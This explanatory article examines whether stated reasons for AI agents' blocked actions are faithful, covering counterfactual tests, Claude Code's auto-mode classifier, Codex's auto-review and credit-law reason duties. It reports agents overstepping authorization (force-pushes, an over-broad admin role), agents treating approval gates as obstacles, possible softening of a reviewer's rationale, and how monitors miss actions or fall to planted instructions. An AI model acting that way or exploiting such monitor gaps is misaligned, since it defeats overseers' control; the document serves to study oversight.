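# Whether the stated reason for an AI agent's refusal is the real one when a second model writes it

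## What a faithful reason is, and what changes when another model writes it

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, send messages, upload files or change a booking. Agents sometimes attempt things they should not, so the companies that run them usually put a check between the model and its tools. People meet the same kind of check when a chatbot refuses a question or a lender's software rejects an application. The refusal often comes with a reason, but in many systems one program makes the decision and another writes the reason. Readers can't tell from the wording alone how much information the second program had about the decision.

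The *decider* is the rule system, classifier or model that determines whether a request goes through. The *explainer* is whatever writes the reason that the agent or person receives, and it may or may not be the decider. The *decision basis* is the facts and rules that the verdict depended on. A reason is *faithful* when it reports the decision basis accurately, and *plausible* when readers find it convincing.

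### Three kinds of refusal

Sometimes the model itself declines a request in its own words, and often it adds why. The same model then makes the decision and explains it, but this does not guarantee that the stated reason is faithful. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a scheme for sorting such refusals, has a class for reasons of capacity, in which the model cites missing access, missing tools or its lack of a body or emotions. When a refusal offers several reasons, annotators use the one nearest to the refusing phrase. The labels therefore record what models state. Even careful labelling cannot show whether a model that cites missing access would have complied if it had access.

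In other cases a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories such as "allowed" and "harmful", stops the exchange from outside. Engineers call a model with this job a *guard model*. According to Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals*, when classifiers intervene while the company's model, Claude, is producing an answer, the response ends with the stop reason "refusal", a category and an explanation. But Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes the same stop reason as "Claude declined to respond." A developer who reads only that line will think Claude made a decision that a classifier made.

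A fixed rule can also block an agent's tool call. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate that applies such rules to agents serving retail, airline and telecom customers. They wrote the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One rule requires the customer to have confirmed the exact exchange being made. The gate runs the rules before a call reaches its tool, and it always gives the same verdict for the same call, evidence and history.

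One product can contain all three, and they may look alike to whoever receives the refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted how many of a guarded system's refusals came from each component and found that the guard's share ranged from 0% to 99% across settings that would look identical in a results table. Outsiders have trouble making that count. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that someone who can only send requests and read the outputs cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system.

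### Convincing and true

In the position paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, should be distinguished from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. They illustrate the difference with a separate "generator" that is trained on human-provided explanations and then writes text to accompany the main model's decisions. This training pushes the generator towards text that resembles a good explanation, but nothing ties that text to what the main model computed, so its faithfulness isn't guaranteed.

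Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that people cannot judge whether a reason is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

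A gate can also block exactly what it should while the reason given for the block is false. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation of a modern neural network. Any readable explanation leaves something out, and the omission will matter on some input. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which cases. That seems fair for a large network, but when a single rule makes the decision, we can still expect a strictly faithful reason. This makes a single rule a good case for studying how a stated reason can fail.

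### A toy upload gate

Suppose a gate blocks uploads if and only if the destination is not on an approved list. An agent tries to upload a log file to an unlisted site. The file happens to contain an access token, which works much like a password. The gate blocks the upload. A separate model, which is given only the request and the verdict, writes that the gate blocked the upload because the file contains an access token.

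The file does contain a token, and leaked tokens are a well-known way to lose control of an account, so most engineers would accept the reason. They could check it with a *counterfactual test*, which means changing part of the request, running the decider again and seeing whether the verdict changes. With two facts that each take two values, there are only four requests to try.

| Destination | Token in the log | Verdict |
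|---|---|---|
| Unlisted | Yes | Blocked (the original request) |
| Unlisted | No | Blocked |
| Listed | Yes | Allowed |
| Listed | No | Allowed |

The verdict changes with the destination and never with the token. The stated reason is true of the request and false of the decision.

Researchers use several tests for this kind of failure, and three of them can be applied to the gate without mathematics. The simplest is to remove the cited fact. If a tester removes the token from the log and changes nothing else, the gate still blocks the upload. If the tester keeps the token but replaces the unlisted site with a listed one, the upload goes through.

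The opposite test keeps only the cited fact. The log still contains the token, but everything else about the request is made unremarkable, which here means using a listed destination. The gate allows the upload, so the token alone is not enough to cause a block. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that reviews such tests (Sun, 2026), gives their usual names as comprehensiveness for removing the cited fact and sufficiency for keeping only that fact. The sufficiency test can mislead because an upload needs some destination, and a website chosen at random will almost certainly be off the list. The gate then blocks the upload, and the token looks sufficient when it is not. Sun criticizes these interventions more generally because they can produce inputs unlike the ones a model normally receives, or remove context that it needs.

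The remaining test is whether the reason helps a reader predict verdicts on similar requests. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) base their measure on this principle in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They show a predictor one case with a model's answer, then ask it to predict the model's answer to a slightly different case. The predictor does this once with the model's explanation and once without it, and they measure how much the explanation improves accuracy. They take the second case from real records, such as those of patients who differ in one or two features, because invented changes tend to produce cases that would never occur.

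A reader who believes the token explanation expects the upload gate to block files with tokens and allow files without them, wherever the files are going. That reader correctly predicts only one of the other three requests in the table, the clean log going to a site on the approved list. Flipping a coin would get one and a half right on average. A reader who is told about the approved list predicts all three correctly.

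Prediction also catches padded reasons that pass the other two tests. Suppose the explainer cites both the token and the unlisted site. The gate allows the upload when both are removed and blocks it when both are kept, so the reason passes, but the reader still does not know which fact matters. A reader who thinks either fact is enough for a block will wrongly predict that the gate blocks a token going to a listed site. One who thinks a block needs both will wrongly predict that it allows a clean log going to an unlisted site. Each reader gets two of the three predictions right.

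The removal test, too, can miss a true reason. Arunkumar V (2026) explains in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* that when several rules each deny the request independently, fixing one leaves the verdict unchanged. Sun regards all such tests as proxies, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Unlike the upload gate, a neural network has no rule that one can simply read, and different proxies can disagree about the same explanation.

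### What the explainer can see

The explainer in the example went wrong because it had to guess. How much an explainer has to guess depends on what its designers give it access to. Casper and colleagues sort auditors' access into black-box (sending queries and seeing outputs), grey-box (some internal information), white-box (all internal information) and outside-the-box (materials such as documentation, code and training data). Explainers' access can be sorted in a similar way, into four levels.

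At the lowest level, the explainer has *only the request and the verdict*, so it must guess the rule. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, compare this to fitting a function to a single data point, which infinitely many functions can do. The token and the unlisted site explain the blocked upload equally well, and a model that learned from human writing may well favour whichever danger people write about more. The explainer could find out which explanation is right by running the four requests through the gate, but at this level it doesn't have permission to query the gate again.

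An explainer that has *the policy text as well* can match the request against written rules, and would probably get the upload gate right. It must still guess whether the running system does what the text says, what is on the list today, and which clause decided the case if several could have. Two of the rules that Sankar and colleagues wrote, for example, are stricter than the policy document they started from. Of the 1,702 calls that their gate stopped in one set of experiments, 164 failed only because of those two rules. An explainer working from the original document could not have given a true reason for stopping those 164 calls.

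An explainer that receives *the decider's scores or written reasoning* has some information about the particular decision. A score can show which category a classifier chose and by what margin, but not which words in the request raised the score. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) includes an explainer of this type. A language model receives a classifier's probabilities for each label as part of its prompt and writes a short explanation, supplying the reasons for those probabilities itself. The two models have no differentiable connection, so training cannot adjust one through the other.

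A decider's written reasoning can be a better source, but, as Sun notes, it may be a coherent justification for an answer the decider reached in some other way. Even a faithful summary of it would then misstate the reason for the verdict. A rule system's record is a safer source. The LEANGUARD gate logs which rules failed and on what evidence, and Sankar and colleagues reproduced all 7,720 decisions by replaying the logs. The agent receives that record along with a hint in ordinary language, such as an instruction to ask the customer for confirmation. Nothing verifies the hint, so it can be wrong even when the record is perfect.

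The deepest level is *the decider's internal activations*, the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. The verdict is computed from these numbers, so anything that influenced it also affected them, but the explainer must guess what they mean. Sheh and Monteath observe that a printout of every weight and activation in a network could be called an explanation, but nobody could use it. They also caution that an explanation drawn from a network's internals may not reflect the operation that made the decision. Casper and colleagues are more optimistic about using internals, for example to check whether a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than a large set of sample conversations.

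An explainer with more access has to guess less, but no level of access makes its reason faithful by itself. One with almost no access can also be right by luck. If the explainer in the example had picked the unlisted site, its reason would have been faithful, but the reader would have had no better grounds for believing it.

### Who needs the true reason

Sheh and Monteath argue that when a service robot surprises someone, an explanation the person will understand and accept can be better than the true one, as long as it is consistent with the behavior people see. They want the true explanation when people need to correct faults, predict how critical systems will behave, or hold someone accountable. Most refusals also call for the true explanation, because whoever receives the reason is likely to act on it.

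A user whose request is refused wants *recourse*, a change that would get the same request allowed. Someone who believes the token explanation will clean the log, try again and be refused again. They also can't contest the rule behind the refusal, because nobody has told them what it is.

An agent is in the same position, except that it may retry within seconds. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks, with either a bare denial or one that named the failed rule and gave a hint. With the fuller denial, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the denied actions, compared with 5.5% after a bare denial. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a study of another permission system, naming the failed condition also improved recovery compared with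 a generic "tool call denied". After the generic message, 70% of cases had at least one more denial. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) reports from experience building agent harnesses that a bare "denied" leads to retries and workarounds, and recommends that a refusal name its source, whether a person, a rule, a safety check or the absence of anyone to ask.

These comparisons are between a true reason and a minimal one or none. They do not show how an agent responds to a false reason, though *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) offers a hint. When a search tool refused, two agents held back from answering 79.5% of the time after a one-word refusal, 83.7% after an explanation and 92.5% after a direct instruction. The wording alone changed how often they held back, so a firmly worded false reason would probably affect them too.

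The token story is dangerous as well as unhelpful for a developer, who will conclude from it that the gate scans files for secrets. The gate doesn't, so it will let the next log containing a token through to any listed site. Vague reasons also cause trouble for developers. In *RuntimeTickets* (2026), a permission system for agents' add-on skills, the gate recorded the same raw reason whether the host system had never granted a permission or the narrower ticket for the task had left it out. A developer would have to fix these two problems in different places. To tell them apart, the researchers recomputed all 1,473 refusals and traced 798 to the host's grant and 675 to ticket rules.

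An auditor has to establish whether a system follows its rules, and stated reasons are evidence of that only if they are faithful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least the ability to query a system, because the answers show how it would really behave. Four queries are enough to test the upload gate, but a system that considers twenty yes-or-no facts would have more than a million combinations to test. Casper and colleagues also warn that explanations built only from altered inputs often misidentify causes. An auditor therefore has good reason to want the decider's own record. Phillips and colleagues accept that different readers need different amounts of detail. A user may need one line and an auditor the full trace of the rule, but both explanations of the blocked upload should name the approved list.

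## How Claude Code and Codex give reasons for blocked actions

Claude Code and Codex are coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. They edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, and in their more cautious settings they ask before doing anything risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many people approve them without reading. Both companies now offer a setting in which a second model answers the prompt. If the second model refuses, the agent receives the refusal and may be the one to tell the developer about it.

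### What Claude Code's classifier receives

Anthropic calls this setting auto mode, and it is now the default for terminal sessions. Most actions never reach the second model, a classifier. Claude Code first applies any rules the developer has set to allow, deny or ask about particular commands, then lets through read-only actions and ordinary edits inside the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, these steps run in a fixed order and the first one that matches decides the outcome, so a block can come from a rule that a person wrote or from a model's judgment.

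Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's design as of March 2026. The classifier used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two stages. In the first, the model was instructed to err on the side of blocking and answered yes or no in a single token (the unit of text that a language model generates). Claude Code ran the action if this answer allowed it. Otherwise, the model received the same prompt with a different final instruction, which asked it to reason carefully, and it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Claude Code blocked the action only if the second verdict was also to block, so the model wrote out reasoning before every block.

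Anthropic's engineers published error rates for the fast filter alone and for the two stages together.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

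In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorized. There were only 52, so the 17% is about nine actions.

If nearly all of the 10,000 employee calls were harmless, the fast filter flagged about 850 of them and the reasoning stage cleared about 810. The reasoning stage therefore reversed most of the filter's decisions rather than just explaining them. It's unclear how much of the change comes from the reasoning itself, because the final instruction also stopped telling the model to err on the side of blocking. The figures also can't show whether the reasoning gave the real reason for the 40 or so calls that Claude Code still blocked.

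The classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic wanted it to judge the agent by its actions, so the engineers removed the agent's own messages, which can argue persuasively for a bad action. They also removed the tool results, because a file or web page can contain an attacker's instructions. When they included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. When they gave it tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that the user had plainly asked for.

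The default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Code also sends it the project's instruction file and, before a command that would discard unsaved work, the result of a check for such work. Anthropic lists the classifier's inputs only for requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the main model's own request, and the documentation doesn't list the inputs for those reviews.

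The classifier's input affects its reason as well as its verdict. Suppose that before the upload in the toy gate example, Claude had opened the log file and found the access token. Claude Code would send the classifier the upload command but not the result of reading the file, so the token could not have been the reason for the block unless it also appeared in the command or in something the user wrote. But the token would still be in Claude's context, and if the developer asked why the upload failed, Claude might well give it as the reason.

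In the original example, the explainer gave a false reason because it had too little information. Here it has more information than the decider, which can also lead to a false reason. A developer who knows what the decider received can easily catch this kind of mistake, because a fact the decider never received cannot have been part of the basis for its decision.

A classifier that doesn't see tool results can sometimes give only a limited reason faithfully. In one incident that Anthropic's engineers describe, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Without tool results, a classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the job's ID in a search or made it up, but it can determine that the user never named that job. "You did not name this job" would therefore be a faithful reason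 for a block. "The agent guessed which job you meant" is just as plausible and happens to be true, but the classifier's input would not show it.

### One label for three findings

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the denial back as the result of its tool call. In the March design, the denial came with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path instead of working around the block. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the reason in most sessions is the name of the rule that the classifier matched, such as [Data Exfiltration], with no written explanation. The developer sees the same label in a short notice and can look up the command and print the rule's full wording. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions between mid-May and August 2026 included a denial by the classifier, according to Anthropic.

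Such a label is a *reason code*, a short standard term for a ground of refusal. US lenders use similar codes when they turn down an application. Unlike free text, a reason code has fixed wording, so a team can count its denials by rule. It also can't include a persuasive detail that played no part in the classifier's decision.

A label can still be wrong. Anthropic writes the rules in prose, and the classifier, itself a model, judges which one fits the action. Unlike the LEANGUARD gate, auto mode has no separate matching step that an engineer could replay. The default list has dozens of entries, and several could plausibly cover the same action, such as pushing a password to a public code repository. A developer who fixes the problem named in the label may then find that another rule still blocks the action.

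Even a correct label may leave out most of the reasons for a decision. Anthropic divides the blocking rules into hard rules, which block any matching action, and soft rules, which block a matching action only if no exception covers it and the user has not specifically asked for it. Production deployments, which release code to the live version of a service, fall under a soft rule, so the verdict on a deployment depends on whether it matches the rule and meets both of these conditions.

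| Does the rule match? | Does an exception apply? | Did the user authorize this action? | Verdict | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Allowed | None |
| Yes | Yes | Irrelevant | Allowed | None |
| Yes | No | Yes | Allowed | None |
| Yes | No | No | Blocked | [Production Deploy] |

The classifier had to reach all three findings in the last row to block the action, but the label gives only the first. [Production Deploy] passes the removal test from the toy gate, because a command that doesn't deploy to production doesn't match the rule. It fails the sufficiency test, because a deployment that the user has specifically requested goes ahead. Someone who took the label to mean that auto mode forbids production deployments would wrongly expect it to block a requested one.

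The built-in rule behind [Data Exfiltration] is a hard one, so no exception or permission can lift the block. The label therefore gives the only finding the block depends on, but the developer still has to work out why the action matched the rule. The classifier treats as external any destination the developer has not listed as trusted, so a match can depend on where the data is going as well as on what it is. For the blocked log file, the label would fit both the explanation about the token and the one about the unlisted site.

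Whether the user gave permission is the hardest finding for the classifier to get right. Anthropic instructs it not to treat a general request as permission. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. An approval normally covers one action. Permission is even harder to determine when an agent delegates work, because the helper agent receives its instructions as if they came from the user, so every task looks authorized. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the helper starts, while the classifier can still detect that the main agent, rather than the user, chose it.

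Anthropic's engineers found that in most of the missed actions they examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It treated a vague request or an earlier approval as permission for a force-push or a deletion. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The classifier let those actions through, so nobody received a reason for them, and Anthropic does not say how many it examined. Still, a classifier that infers permission where there is none may also miss permission that the user did give. The label names only the danger, which the classifier seems to judge well, and leaves out its finding on permission, which it has trouble judging. If it missed the user's permission, the developer would get a label that was right about the danger but gave no sign that the classifier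 had misread the request.

One of the blocks that Anthropic reports from its own offices shows how an accurate reason can leave out useful information. A developer asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier detected the mismatch. Granting permissions is on the default list of blocked actions, so "granting permissions" would have been an accurate label. But the developer had asked Claude to grant a permission, and that label would have left out that Claude chose one far broader than requested.

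The remedies Anthropic suggests after a denial correspond to the three findings. A developer can list a destination as trusted, which affects whether the rule matches, write an exception for a routine command, or tell Claude in the next message that the action was intended. The label doesn't show which remedy is right, so developers have to judge from what the command was trying to do. They also need to know whether the rule is hard or soft, because telling Claude that an upload was intended won't lift a [Data Exfiltration] block.

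Users can also create blocks. If someone writes "don't push" during a session, the classifier blocks pushes that the default rules would allow. It finds these instructions by rereading the conversation at each check, so it can lose one if Claude Code drops the message when condensing a long conversation. The faithful reason for such a block would be that the user said not to push. In its description of these boundaries, Anthropic does not say what label, if any, the block carries.

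### When nothing judged the action

When the classifier fails to reach a verdict, Claude Code usually blocks the action as a precaution. The true reason is then the failed check, which doesn't indicate whether the action is safe. Anthropic's error reference lists separate messages for these cases. In an interactive session, the developer sees a faint line reading "Not run · auto mode's check had no usable answer". The message to Claude can include the cause, such as a timeout, an overloaded server or a lost connection. If a developer's own script changes a command after the review, the denial gives the change as the reason.

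Until version 2.1.225, Claude Code gave Claude the wrong reason for some blocked actions. The classifier is a language model that Claude Code reaches through Anthropic's servers, where a separate safety filter checks the requests it receives. Something earlier in a conversation can trigger the filter, which then refuses the request before the classifier has judged the action. When this happened, Claude received the same rejection message as for a genuine block, even though the classifier had made no judgment.

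Because of the mistake, Claude Code counted these refusals towards the limit at which auto mode pauses, which is three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An agent that believes its action was dangerous will also look for a safer version, even though the problem is in the conversation and any other action that needs review would go through the same filter. Claude Code now tells Claude that the denial is not a judgment about the action, and to carry on with other tasks instead of retrying.

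A different message can still mislead people who run Claude Code through Amazon's Bedrock service. If their account lacks permission to use the classifier's model, they get a message that the model is "temporarily unavailable". But waiting doesn't help, because every attempt fails until someone grants access. Anthropic describes a similar fault in versions before 2.1.216, where an expired login made every check fail with this message until Claude Code renewed the login.

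Ordinary code picks the message, so engineers can find and fix errors like these by tracing which failure leads to which text. They can't trace a classifier's choice of label this way.

### How Codex passes on a reviewer's rationale

Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and normally keeps its commands off the network. When it needs to go further, it asks for approval. In auto-review mode, a separate Codex agent answers that request instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI separated the two roles because training pushes the main agent to finish the user's task, so it may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

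According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer decides whether to allow an action and returns its decision with a *rationale*, a free-text reason. If the reviewer denies the action, Codex passes the rationale to the main agent and instructs it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The main agent must continue in a materially safer way or stop and ask the user.

The Codex reviewer also sees more than Claude Code's classifier. It receives a condensed transcript with the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action awaiting approval. It can run read-only checks to fill in missing context, though it rarely does. OpenAI leaves out the main agent's hidden reasoning. If the contents of the log file appeared in the transcript, the reviewer could truthfully cite the token as its reason for blocking the upload. The drawback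 is that the reviewer also reads the main agent's own account of what it is doing, which Anthropic removed, among other things, from its classifier's input after the classifier did worse with it.

Because the same agent decides and explains, it doesn't have to guess at somebody else's rule, though its rationale can still be unfaithful.

OpenAI gives users more information about the decision than a rule label does. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a policy based on risk levels. The reviewer can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions where the policy allows them. It approves a high-risk action only if the user has given enough authorization and no rule forbids it, and it denies every critical-risk action. The Codex app can show the risk level and an assessment of the user's authorization next to the verdict. A developer who sees a high-risk action with weak authorization can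 tell that clearer permission might have changed the verdict, while a developer who sees only the label [Production Deploy] has to know the policy to work that out.

The reason the user reads can differ from the one the reviewer gave. When the main agent stops to ask for help, it writes its own message, which may shorten or soften the reviewer's rationale or add facts from the agent's own work that played no part in the review. OpenAI's description of the process does not require the agent to repeat the reviewer's words. The user may therefore be unable to tell which parts of the message came from the reviewer and which came from the agent.

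*Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI*, a change to Codex's open-source code, includes an optional rationale from the reviewer in the review data that Codex sends to client apps, so an app could display the reviewer's own words. Codex also stores transcripts of review sessions on the developer's machine by default. Anyone with those files could compare what the reviewer wrote with what the main agent later told the user.

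Denials are rare, at least at OpenAI. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from the company's own use, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. The snapshot is small, but they also report that across OpenAI's internal deployment, Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials.

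Trębacz and colleagues credit the rationale with giving Codex enough information to continue safely. They may be right, but the recovery rate alone doesn't establish it, because Codex is also told to find a safer alternative, and a capable agent might do so after a bare denial. Sankar and colleagues found that fuller denials helped agents recover somewhat more often than bare ones, but Trębacz and colleagues report no such comparison for Codex. Even a rationale that helps Codex recover might be false. A vague warning about data leaving the company could steer an agent to a safer path even if the reviewer had objected to something else.

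Codex, like Claude Code, distinguishes timeouts from denials. It tells the main agent that a timeout does not prove an action unsafe. If the reviewer's answer is unreadable, Codex does not run the action.

Users can also learn more about a particular denial by approving one retry of the exact action that the reviewer denied. The retry goes through review again with the approval in the transcript, though the reviewer may still refuse if the policy does not let users overrule that kind of denial. The action is the same but the authorization has changed, so if the reviewer now allows it, the lack of authorization was probably part of the basis for the denial. One retry is weak evidence, because a model may not give the same verdict twice.

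### Category and explanation in Claude API refusals

Anthropic also attaches reasons to refusals in its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. A developer can tell which part of the system refused from the form of the response. Only a classifier's refusal has separate fields for a category and an explanation. Anthropic says that a failed check on the input produces an error code, and that a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text.

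Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories:

- cyber harm, such as help with malware;
- biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods;
- help with developing competing AI models;
- requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning;
- a general category for other areas of the usage policy.

Some categories help a developer more than others. A refusal over competing models rests on Anthropic's commercial terms, which a developer would be unlikely to guess if the refusal came without a category. For requests about internal reasoning, Anthropic advises developers to change the prompt to ask for a short explanation or a summary instead. A developer learns little from the general category except that the other four did not apply.

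A category is best read as a report of what the classifier flagged. Anthropic warns that legitimate security work can trigger the cyber category, and gives similar warnings for the biology, machine learning and general categories. So the classifier's choice of the cyber category can be the real reason for a block even when the request was harmless.

If a developer has turned on automatic fallback, the API also uses the category to choose another Claude model to answer the request. The category also determines whether Anthropic charges for a refusal that comes before any output. Anthropic charges if the refusal concerns biology, competing models or internal reasoning, because it measures few false positives in those categories, but it does not charge for cyber or general refusals. The pricing therefore gives a hint about how far to trust each label, although the labels all look alike in the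 response.

In two documented examples, the explanation field adds very little to the category. Anthropic's example for the cyber category is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." For the same category, the documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a sentence about "violative cyber content" and Anthropic's usage policy. Neither example mentions anything in the request. They look like stock sentences that restate the category, but two examples aren't enough to be sure.

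Anthropic does not say who or what writes the explanation. A person could have written one sentence per category in advance, or a model could write a new one each time. If a model writes it, it matters whether that model received the request, the classifier's scores or only the category. Anthropic says that the text may change and that developers should display it but not build software that depends on its wording. Developers who follow this advice will show users a reason without knowing where it came from.

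Both fields are empty when a refusal fits no named category. Leaving them empty frustrates developers, but it is better than inventing a reason.

The person using the application may never see Anthropic's explanation of a refusal. Anthropic recommends that developers create user-friendly messages for refusals, so the developer also explains the refusal, based on a category and a sentence. With fallback turned on, the user may get an answer from a different model, while the reason for the switch stays in the response data. For about an hour afterwards, the API can send later turns of that conversation straight to the fallback model. No classifier refuses those turns, so they have no category, even though the earlier refusal is the reason a different model is answering.

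### What the published tests measured

Anthropic has extensively tested whether auto mode blocks the right actions. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The safety organization Apollo Research also attacked auto mode's classifier with synthetic cases. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context about the environment it was protecting.

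Anthropic also commissioned another firm, Trajectory Labs, to run a comparison using web pages and other content with planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review mode, 5.83% succeeded, though OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the result. In similar tests by OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of attacks in three categories of planted instructions.

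All of these figures describe decisions to block or allow actions. Anthropic's two accounts of auto mode and the paper by Trębacz and colleagues report no test of whether the reasons are accurate. A classifier could block 89% of dangerous commands but mislabel many of them, and none of these tests would detect it.

Either company could easily run a basic test of the labels. For a blocked production deployment, testers could change one finding at a time, by using a harmless destination, adding an exception or having the user request that exact deployment. They would run each version several times, since the classifier's verdicts may vary, and record both the verdict and the label. They could then show developers the original label and ask them to predict the other verdicts. For Codex, testers could do the same with the reviewer's rationale and again with the main agent's message to the user.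 If developers predicted well from the rationale but badly from the message, that would suggest the main agent was leaving out or changing the true reason.

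## What credit law requires of a stated reason

Anthropic can choose how much a label such as [Production Deploy] reveals about a decision, but federal law requires US lenders to give rejected applicants the real reasons. Lenders also had to deal with separate explainers long before AI companies did, because a scoring system produces only a number and somebody has to turn it into reasons.

### The duty to give reasons

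The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars creditors from discriminating by race, religion, sex, age and several other characteristics. In 1976 Congress amended it to require creditors to explain their refusals as well. A creditor that turns down an application, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit must send an *adverse action notice*. The notice either gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. For a new application, the creditor must send it within 30 days of receiving all the information it needs.

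Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, a federal rule, requires the stated reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal grounds for the decision. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal policies or didn't reach the passing score. Those statements would be true of almost any refusal, so they wouldn't help an applicant work out what went wrong.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, also publishes official comments on how to apply it. Its comments on this section, *Comment for 1002.9*, come close to legally defining a faithful reason.

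### What a lender must include and what it may leave out

The comments require the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". When a scoring system made the decision, the lender may cite only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the upload gate were a lender, the story about the access token would break both rules, because it cites a fact that the gate doesn't use and omits the approved list.

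A lender must give its actual reason for denying credit, not a more plausible one. If it turns down a car loan because of the car's age, it must give "age of automobile" as the reason, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan.

Many lenders score an application first and then have a person review it. The reasons for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the lender refused the application on the score alone, it must cite scored factors. If the application passed the scoring stage and a reviewer then refused it, the lender must cite what the reviewer looked at, even if the scoring system had considered the same factors. If the score fell in a middle range where a reviewer had to decide, the lender must give reasons from both stages. A lender that automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy must name the bankruptcy in the notice.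 The same rule would suit Claude Code, where more than one kind of check can block an action.

The comments treat missing information in a similar way. A lender may refuse an application for being incomplete if it didn't have enough data to decide, but it can't give that reason if it had enough data and decided against the applicant.

Lenders often pick reasons from a checklist, such as the one in Regulation B's sample forms. Under an appendix to the regulation, ticking the closest reason on the list isn't enough if the lender used a different one. For instance, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", because the form's "insufficient credit references" is too broad.

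The CFPB (2024) applied this principle to AI models in Circular 2023-03, guidance that it has since withdrawn. If a lender used a model that rejected someone because of their profession, the CFPB wrote, the lender probably could not lawfully give "insufficient projected income" as the reason, even if it believed that the profession mattered because it indicated future income. The CFPB also wrote that a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to name the type of shop, since "purchasing history" would be too vague. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission accused a credit card company, CompuCredit, of limiting accounts partly because customers had shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

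Lenders also don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The comments don't set a number of reasons, though they advise that more than four are unlikely to help.

Under these rules, "destination" would be an acceptable reason for blocking the upload. It is faithful, and it would stop the developer from wasting time on the token. But the developer still couldn't predict which sites the gate would accept, because the word doesn't show whether the gate uses a list of approved sites, a list of banned ones or some other test. Applicants for credit can usually guess whether a factor was too high or too low, since few people would think that a lender held a long residence against them. This is harder with a factor such as the number of credit cards someone has, because a lender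 might object to too few or too many.

### Picking reasons from a scorecard

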